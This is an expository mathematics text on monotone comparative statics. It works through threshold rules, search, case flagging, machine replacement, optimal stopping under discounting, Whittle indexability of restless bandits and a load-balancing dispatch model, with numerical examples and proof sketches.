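If site 1 is strictly better at some belief, site 2 is never strictly better at any higher belief. This is the weak single crossing condition from earlier, so some nondecreasing selection exists.

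The proof is by induction on n. With one search left, D₁ is the constant C₁ − C₂, so the property holds. Now suppose that threshold rules are optimal with n or fewer searches left, but that D_{n+1} is negative at some belief and positive at a higher one.

1. D_{n+1} is continuous, so there is a belief z between the two where it is zero and where it is positive at points arbitrarily close above z.
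2. At each of these points, take the best plan that starts with site 1 and the best plan that starts with site 2, both following the optimal threshold rules after the first search. The search continues only after failures, so each plan is just a fixed list of sites, such as 1, 2, 1, 2. There are finitely many lists of a given length, so one pair of lists, H starting with 1 and L starting with 2, must be best at points arbitrarily close to z.
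3. The expected cost of a fixed list is p times its cost if the target starts at site 1, plus 1 − p times its cost if the target starts at site 2. So the cost of H minus the cost of L is a straight line in p.
4. This line is zero at z and positive at points just above it, so it slopes upwards. It is therefore negative at p = 0 and positive at p = 1.

The rest of the proof shows that no such pair of lists can produce this line when a + b > 1.

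### Why the upward crossing is impossible

The first part of the argument shows that, at every point along the lists, H has included site 1 either the same number of times as L or exactly one more.

The example above shows why. The odds p/(1 − p) start at 1 and, after the first search and the move, are about 0.58 under H and 1.73 under L. If the same threshold rule now gives different actions, L must search site 1 because it has the higher belief, and H must search site 2. Each list then includes site 1 once. The failed searches halve the odds under L and double them under H, so H now has the higher belief. If the actions differ again, H searches site 1 and L searches site 2. This alternation continues because, when a + b > 1, moves bring the odds closer together without reversing the order of the beliefs.

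The second part compares costs. One can turn L into H by repeatedly replacing a neighbouring pair 2, 1 with 1, 2, and at most once replacing a single 2 with a 1. For example, 2121 becomes 1221 and then 1212. Changing the two-search list 2, 1 to 1, 2 saves an expected (1 − α₁)C₂ if the target starts at site 1, because the searcher may find it before searching site 2. It adds an expected (1 − α₂)C₁ if the target starts at site 2. The change in expected cost therefore falls as p rises, which is the opposite of what the contradiction requires.

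It is harder to determine whether later swaps raise or lower the cost. After several moves, the target's starting site matters less, so a swap may raise the cost from both starting sites or lower it from both. Li therefore looks for a positive number t such that each change in the list adds at most t times as much to the cost from site 1 as it adds to the cost from site 2. The values of t that work for a swap form an interval. Li shows that one can arrange the changes so that these intervals are nested, and that a single t works for all of them.

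Let d₁ and d₂ be the cost of H minus the cost of L when the target starts at site 1 and site 2, respectively. Adding up the changes gives d₁ ≤ t·d₂, so if d₂ is negative, d₁ must be too. This contradicts the upward-sloping line, which requires d₂ < 0 < d₁. In the example, using 1212 instead of 2121 lowers the cost by about 0.79 if the target starts at site 1 and raises it by about 0.79 if it starts at site 2.

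### Resolving the ties

As in the earlier example of weak single crossing, always breaking ties in favour of the same site may not give a threshold rule.

Li instead defines the cutoff p* as the supremum of the beliefs at which site 2 is strictly better, or 0 if there are none. If site 1 were strictly better at some belief below p*, the crossing property would fail, because site 2 is strictly better at some higher belief. So site 2 is optimal below p*, possibly in a tie. Above p*, site 2 is never strictly better, so site 1 is optimal. The searcher breaks ties in favour of site 2 below p* and site 1 above it, and may choose either if there is a tie at p*.

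This weak form of the property also holds when the number of searches is unlimited. A searcher who always looks at the likelier site succeeds on each search with at least a fixed positive probability, so the expected cost is bounded. Li uses this to show that the costs with at most n searches converge to the unlimited cost at the same rate for all beliefs. If D were negative at one belief and positive at a higher one in the unlimited problem, the same would be true of D_n for large n, which the induction has ruled out. A strict version of the property might not hold in the limit.

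The same limiting argument covers extreme cases, such as a target that never leaves one site or a search that never overlooks the target. When a + b < 1, each move reverses the order of the beliefs, so comparing lists doesn't work. The proof uses MacPhee and Jordan's method instead. With three or more sites, the belief is no longer a single number, and it is not known whether a similar argument works.

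## How an optimal threshold moves with a parameter

A decision maker who uses a threshold rule chooses only the cutoff. The cutoff is the choice variable x, and the parameter can be anything that affects the value of a higher cutoff, such as the loss from a mistake or the discount rate.

### Flagging harmful cases

Suppose a reviewer flags a case if its score is at least θ. Scores can be 1, 2 or 3, so θ runs from 1, which flags everything, to 4, which flags nothing. The three scores have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a harmless case, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a harmful one. One case in five is harmful. The loss is 1 for a false alarm and L for a miss.

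With θ = 2, the reviewer flags 40% of harmless cases and misses 10% of harmful ones, so the expected cost per case is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 × L. The full list is:

| θ | Expected cost | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 10 | L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.32 + 0.02L | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.08 + 0.08L | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 2.48 |
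| 4 | 0.2L | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Best θ | | 4 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best threshold falls from 4 to 3 at L = 2/3, to 2 at L = 4 and to 1 at L = 24.

The direction is the same for any score distributions. Let A(θ) be the probability that a case is a false alarm and M(θ) the probability that it is a miss, so that the expected cost is A(θ) + L·M(θ). Let θ be best at L and θ' at a higher L'. Adding the two optimality conditions cancels the false alarms and leaves

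(L' − L)(M(θ') − M(θ)) ≤ 0.

So misses never become more likely as L rises. If θ is optimal at one value of L and a higher threshold θ' is optimal at a larger value, the two must miss equally often, because raising the threshold can't reduce misses. They must also raise equally many false alarms, because otherwise θ' would raise fewer and the reviewer would prefer it at both values of L. This is possible only if no case ever has a score from θ to θ' − 1. Except for moves across such unused scores, the best threshold never rises with L, however the reviewer breaks ties.

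This proof doesn't assume that higher scores indicate more harm. That assumption matters for whether a threshold is a good way to use the score at all. In the example, the probability of each score for a harmful case, divided by its probability for a harmless one, rises from 1/6 to 1 to 6. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property, under which, as Quah and Strulovici note, higher signals lead to higher actions. Suppose instead that scores 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for harmless cases and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for harmful ones. At L = 10, the best rule flags scores 1 and 3 but not 2, with an expected loss of 0.52, while the best threshold has an expected loss of 0.8. The best threshold still falls as L rises, as the proof predicts. It is 4 when L is below 2/3, 3 when L is between 2/3 and 9, and 1 when L is above 9.

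A larger share of harmful cases also lowers the threshold. Dividing the expected cost by the share of harmless cases doesn't change the best θ, and the rescaled cost depends on L and the share of harmful cases only through L times the odds of harm. Raising that share from 20% to 50% raises the odds from 1/4 to 1, which has the same effect on the best θ as multiplying L by four.

### Why better information has no direction

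Suppose a better test gives every harmless case a score of 1 and every harmful case a score of 3. A threshold of 2 or 3 then classifies every case correctly, so both are best at any positive L. Switching to the better test therefore lowers the best threshold from 4 to 2 or 3 at L = 0.5, but raises it from 1 to 2 or 3 at L = 30.

A higher L reduces the gain from every increase in the threshold, or leaves it the same. The better test raises the gain from some increases and lowers the gain from others. With the better test, raising θ from 1 to 2 avoids more false alarms and no longer misses any harmful cases, so the gain rises from 0.48 − 0.02L to 0.8. Raising θ from 3 to 4 misses every harmful case and avoids no false alarms, so the gain falls from 0.08 − 0.12L to −0.2L. Payoffs therefore have neither increasing nor decreasing differences in the threshold and the quality of the test.

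The reviewer should flag a case when its probability of being harmful is at least 1/(1 + L), whatever the test. A better test doesn't change this cutoff, but it does change which scores imply a probability that high. Lehmann's 1988 method compares how informative two signals are, and Quah and Strulovici extend it to payoffs that satisfy interval dominance. A more informative signal lets the decision maker do better, but it needn't lead to a higher or a lower cutoff score.

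### When to replace a machine

A machine costs 0, 1, 3 and 6 to run in its first four periods, after which it stops working. A new one costs K. If the owner replaces each machine after n periods, the average cost per period is (K + S(n))/n, where S(n) is the total running cost over n periods:

| n | S(n) | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
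| 3 | 4 | 2.67 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Best n | | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |

The payoff is the negative of average cost, −K/n − S(n)/n. The second term depends only on n, so it doesn't affect increasing differences. Raising n to n' changes the first term by K(1/n − 1/n'), which strictly rises with K because waiting longer to replace the machine spreads its price over more periods. Payoffs therefore have strictly increasing differences in n and K, and no selection of optimal replacement times can fall as K rises. This result doesn't require running costs to rise with age, so it holds even for a machine that needs an expensive overhaul in its third period and then runs cheaply for years.

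The owner must minimise cost per period rather than the total cost of one machine, K + S(n). K doesn't affect which n minimises that total, and an owner who minimised it would replace the machine after one period at any K.

The proof also covers machines that wear out at random. Suppose all machines are alike and wear independently, and the owner replaces each one when its wear reaches θ. The long-run average cost is (K + S(θ))/T(θ), where S(θ) is now the expected running cost before replacement and T(θ) is the expected time until replacement. A higher θ can't shorten that time, so −K/T(θ) has increasing differences in θ and K. The smallest and largest optimal wear thresholds therefore never fall as K rises.

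Higher running costs can make replacement earlier or later. Multiplying every period's cost by the same factor greater than 1 is equivalent to dividing K by that factor, so the owner replaces no later than before. Adding the same amount to every period's cost raises the average by that amount at every n, so the replacement time doesn't change. Adding 4 to the first period's cost alone is equivalent to raising K by 4. When K = 4, this delays replacement from two periods to three.

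### Stopping a project whose profits change sign

Suppose a project earns a profit of u(s) at time s, which may be negative, and its owner can stop it at any time without cost. If the owner stops at x and the discount rate is δ, the project is worth

V(x,δ) = ∫₀ˣ e^(−δs) u(s) ds.

A lower discount rate makes later profits matter more, so one would expect the owner to stop later. The calculus approach can't prove this, because the best stopping time changes only by jumping from one local peak of the value to another. The peaks occur at the dates when profits turn from positive to negative, and these dates don't depend on δ.

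Single crossing can fail too. Quah and Strulovici explain why in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (2013), with a project that makes a profit, then a loss, then another profit. Suppose these are 2, −4 and 6 in successive years, and compare an impatient owner with a discount factor of 0.4 to a patient one with 0.8:

| Stop after | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
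| 2 years | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 3 years | 1.36 | 2.64 |

The impatient owner stops after one year and the patient owner after three, as expected. But if they could only stop immediately or after two years, the patient owner would stop immediately and the impatient owner would wait. The interval dominance order doesn't restrict preferences between these two options, because stopping after two years is never best when stopping after one year is possible.

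Quah and Strulovici prove the general result with their 2009 derivative test. Lowering the rate from δ to δ' multiplies the marginal value of continuing at time x by e^((δ − δ')x). This factor is positive and rises with x, as the test requires. So the set of optimal stopping times rises in the strong set order as the discount rate falls, however often profits change sign. In the example, the change from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the values of the three years' profits by 1, 2 and 4.

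Ties cause few problems here, because two dates can both be optimal at two different rates only if profits between them are zero almost everywhere. Otherwise, the lower rate would put more weight on later profits and make the later date strictly better at that rate.

The factor is also at least 1, so the payoffs satisfy conditional increasing differences. The result therefore still holds if the owner must pay in advance for a lease whose price rises with its length. Conditional increasing differences also imply that a lower rate never reduces the value of the best plan, although a lower rate can reduce the value of a fixed plan, such as stopping after two years. Arrow and Levhari had proved a version of this for continuous profits in 1969 and used it to show that an investment has a unique internal rate of return.

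### What patience does when profits are uncertain

Quah and Strulovici later extended the result to random profits, with a stopping payment that may also be random. One person counts as more patient than another if the ratio of the first person's discount weights to the second's never falls over time. With probability one, the more patient person stops no earlier than the other, as in the earlier search example. The general theorem also covers searchers who learn about the market as they go and whose search costs vary. It implies that a more patient person trying several unrelated risky options, with a safe one to fall back on, spends at least as long on each risky option.

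The theorem requires that the person be free to stop at any date, as the choice between zero and two years showed, and that the payment on stopping be nonnegative. Suppose stopping means paying for a clean-up that costs 10 now or 15 next year. With a discount factor of 0.4, waiting costs 6 in present value, so the person waits. With a factor of 0.8, it costs 12, so the more patient person stops now.

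The result can also fail if the person controls how fast things happen. In one of Quah and Strulovici's examples, a state x starts at 0 and the person moves it up at speed 1 or 2. When x is between 1 and 10, the person earns M per unit of time at either speed. Beyond 10 they lose M, so everyone stops at x = 10. Below 1, the slow speed earns 1 per unit of time and the fast speed loses 0.01. If M is 100 and the discount rate is 0.1, the person hurries to x = 1, slows down and stops at time 9.5. If the discount rate is 10, the large profits are too distant to matter at first, so the person starts slowly before speeding up, and stops at about time 9.6. The threshold is the same at both discount rates, but the more patient person reaches it sooner.

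Quah and Strulovici prove that the set of states in which it is worth continuing never shrinks as patience rises, if the state summarises everything relevant about the past and the payment on stopping is nonnegative. They need further assumptions to conclude that stopping times rise too. It is enough that the state is a single number subject to random shocks, that a higher state always raises current profits, and that stopping pays nothing.

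### Subsidies for doing nothing

In a restless bandit problem, a controller has many projects but can work on only a few at a time, and the idle ones keep changing state. Finding the best plan is intractable in general. As a shortcut, Whittle proposed in 1988 to analyze each project separately, with a hypothetical subsidy γ for every period it is left idle. The project is indexable if the set of states in which idling is optimal only grows as γ rises, from no states to all of them. The Whittle index of a state is then the smallest subsidy at which idling is optimal there, and the controller works on the projects with the highest indices.

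Indexability is thus a monotonicity result with the subsidy γ as the parameter. If idling is action 1 and working is action 0, the best action must be nondecreasing in γ in every state. Subsidizing idleness does not guarantee this, because the subsidy rewards idling in later periods as well as today, and working today may allow more idling later.

Suppose a project lasts three periods and there is no discounting. Working on it in the first period earns 4 and leaves nothing more to earn. If it is left idle in the first period, working on it earns 2.5 in each of the other two.

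| Subsidy | Idle first | Work first | Best first action | Total idle periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | Idle | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | Work | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | Idle | 3 |

The best first action goes from idling to working and back, so the project isn't indexable. Total idle time still rises with the subsidy, and it does so for every project. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2020), in *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm to compute Whittle index*, prove this with a two-point argument that compares whole policies. Let R be a policy's expected discounted reward without the subsidy and I its expected discounted idle time, so that the total is R + γI. If one policy is optimal at γ and another, with idle time I', is optimal at a higher γ', adding the two optimality conditions gives

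(γ' − γ)(I' − I) ≥ 0.

This is the law of supply again, with idle time as the output and the subsidy as its price. The law doesn't determine the action in any particular state.

The two plans to compare are idling now and working now, each followed by optimal choices. When the subsidy γ rises slightly, each plan's value rises in proportion to its total idle time. So the advantage of idling now grows with γ if the plan that idles first contains more total idle time than the other, and shrinks if it contains less. In the table, at subsidies of 0.5 and 2, idling first gives one idle period and working first gives two, so the advantage shrinks.

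The optimal policy changes at a tie, where the value has a kink. Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index for Dynamic Multichannel Access*, point out that the slopes on the two sides of the kink correspond to different ways of breaking the tie.

### Sending jobs to servers with unknown queues

*Load Balancing with Partial Queue Information* (Chadaga and Modiano, 2026) studies a dispatcher that sends jobs to one of several servers in each period and learns a server's backlog only when it picks that server. Each server's queue holds up to m jobs, and only the dispatcher adds jobs to it. For a single server, the dispatcher must decide how many periods to wait before picking it again, so the threshold is a whole number of periods.

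In the first model, the dispatcher fills the server's queue whenever it picks that server. Each pick therefore returns the server to the same state, as in a machine replacement problem. Suppose a server has room for one job and finishes it in any given period with probability 1/2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Picking the server every period earns 0.5 per period, a discounted total of 5. Picking it every second period, with a subsidy γ in each period it is not picked, is worth (γ + 0.9 × 0.75)/(1 − 0.81), which equals 5 when γ = 0.275. Above that subsidy, it is better to pick the server every second period, and above about 0.536, every third.

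In general, Chadaga and Modiano find a nondecreasing sequence W(1), W(2), ... such that waiting n periods is optimal if W(n) ≤ γ ≤ W(n + 1). They conclude that the optimal wait is nondecreasing in γ. Two waits can tie when γ equals one of these numbers, but the conclusion holds however the dispatcher breaks the tie. Suppose n satisfies the inequalities at γ and n' satisfies them at a higher γ'. Then W(n' + 1) ≥ γ' > γ ≥ W(n). Because the sequence is nondecreasing, n' + 1 must be greater than n, and since both are whole numbers, n' is at least n.

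In the second model, a server accepts new jobs only when it is empty. Picking it too early reveals its backlog but earns nothing. The best wait therefore depends on the last observed backlog q, and Chadaga and Modiano prove that it is no shorter after a larger backlog. They have no formula for these waits, so they look for a condition that makes all of them nondecreasing in γ. Define active time as the expected discounted number of periods in which the dispatcher picks the server. The condition compares two plans at the moment each wait ends. Picking the server now and continuing optimally must involve at least as much active time as idling now and continuing optimally. (The paper's definitions swap the labels of the two plans, but its proofs use them in this sense.)

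The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best wait after some backlog is shorter at γ₀ than at a slightly lower subsidy γ₀ − ε, and consider the moment when the shorter wait ends.

1. At γ₀ it is optimal to pick the server at that moment. At γ₀ − ε it is strictly better to idle.
2. So, at γ₀, the value of picking first rises faster with the subsidy than the value of idling first.
3. These slopes equal the plans' total idle times. Picking first therefore involves more idle time, and less active time, than idling first, which contradicts the condition.

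The first step is correct because Chadaga and Modiano always take the shortest optimal wait, so the dispatcher idles only when idling is strictly better. If it broke ties differently at the two subsidies, the two actions could be equally good at both, and there would be no contradiction.

The second step doesn't follow as written. A change in the ranking between γ₀ − ε and γ₀ shows that one value rises faster than the other somewhere between them, but not necessarily at γ₀. A wait measured in whole periods also changes only in jumps, which happen at ties, where the values may have kinks and so no single slope. The slopes just below γ₀ are those of policies with the longer wait, but the condition is about the policy with the shorter wait.

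The proposition is still true for subsidies between 0 and m, and the gap can be closed by comparing idle times at the tie itself:

1. Let π be the policy that uses the shortest optimal waits at γ₀. Other optimal policies can differ from it only at ties. For each backlog, only the moment when the shortest wait ends can be tied, because waiting longer strictly improves the odds that the server is empty.
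2. By the condition, idling once at such a tie and then returning to π involves at least as much idle time as following π throughout. Repeating the argument shows that idling at these ties every time does too. So π has the least idle time of all the policies that are optimal at γ₀.
3. Only finitely many combinations of waits matter near γ₀, because after a long enough wait the server is almost certainly empty and picking it is strictly better. Any policy that is optimal just below γ₀ is therefore also optimal at γ₀. Since a lower subsidy hurts a policy in proportion to its idle time, π remains optimal just below γ₀.
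4. So the shortest optimal waits just below γ₀ are no longer than those at γ₀. They can't become shorter just above γ₀ either, since a strict preference for idling survives a small change in the subsidy.

The condition is easy to check when the discount factor β is at most 1/2. Picking the server now contributes 1 to active time, whereas after idling now, active time can be at most β + β² + … = β/(1 − β), which is at most 1. Chadaga and Modiano also verify the condition at any discount factor for queues that hold at most two jobs.

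Akbarzadeh and Mahajan had already shown that any project is indexable if the discount factor is below 1/2, or if working on it always resets it to the same probability distribution, as in the first model. Chadaga and Modiano add the formula for the first model and the result for short queues in the second. Indexability remains unproved for longer queues in the second model. Chadaga and Modiano computed the best waits for queues of up to 4, 6 and 10 jobs, with a discount factor of 0.99 and one service rate, and every wait rose with the subsidy.
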